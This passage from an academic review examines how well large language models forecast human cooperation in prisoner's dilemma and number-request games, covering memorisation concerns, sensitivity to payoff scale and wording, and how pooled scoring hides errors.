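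Exposure to published results does not ensure accurate forecasts. Dal Bó's findings had been public for about twenty years when Zheng and colleagues ran their test, but the models still missed the effect of δ. GPT-4o also failed to match the 2012 results of the number-request game until Manning and Horton gave it suitable descriptions.

New experiments give a better answer to the objection that models may have memorised the results. Manning and Horton generated games that almost certainly had no published results, and Na and colleagues used data released after the reported knowledge cutoffs of their main models. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, many of them published after its training data ended. These studies make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of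 the models' success, but none of them involves the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A convincing test for that game would need new sessions, or a model whose training ended before the results appeared.

### Changes in wording

Payoff scale seems to make little difference to how people open a match, but it can strongly affect how language models play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect also depended on the language of the instructions.

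Han and colleagues also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under the "selfish" description. A description can therefore have the opposite effect to the one its words suggest, which is a problem for a method that relies on descriptions.

The way researchers collect a model's answers also affects how closely they match human play. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments in game theory*, simulated 121 one-shot games, including prisoner's dilemmas. When they asked a Llama model for its choice directly, its cooperation looked almost random. Its pattern of cooperation resembled the human one more closely after they guided it through reasoning steps and used a second model to filter out illogical answers. With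 the same procedure, average cooperation was 40% for Llama, 57% for Qwen and 72% for Mistral, compared with 48% for people.

Refining the procedure after seeing the human results is also a form of fitting, so the match on those 121 games is not a forecast. However, Cera Palatsi and colleagues registered predictions for games outside the original range of payoffs, which researchers could now test with new participants.

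Manning and Horton addressed this problem by fixing the model, the instructions and the descriptions before collecting human choices. This makes the measured error fair for that exact wording. To see how much the forecasts depend on wording, a researcher could also register several equivalent versions, for example with payoffs in cents and in dollars, and report how much the forecasts differ.

### Errors that pooling hides

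Suppose people choose high numbers in one game and low numbers in another, and a simulation predicts the reverse. If the researcher pools the choices from both games, the simulated and human distributions can still match perfectly.

Something like this may have happened in the number-request games. Na and colleagues' main score combined all the games with the same bonus rule, and the best single feature raised it from 12.2 to 73.5. When they compared each simulated request with human choices in that game, the simulation without a profile did better. A profile can therefore improve the match to the overall mix of choices while making it harder to predict how a change in payoffs will affect them, which is usually what someone designing a game wants to know.

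Manning and Horton used data from the same experiment and scored each game separately. Their calibrated agents did better than the unadjusted model. The two teams used different models, descriptions and measures, so their results do not contradict each other. Scoring each game separately is still safer, because it counts errors that would otherwise cancel out.

Averages can also hide differences between people within one game. On the grid network, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people but 7 among the simulated players. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with random ones brought the round-to-round changes closer to the human data, but the remaining players still responded to their neighbours' moves differently from the way people did.
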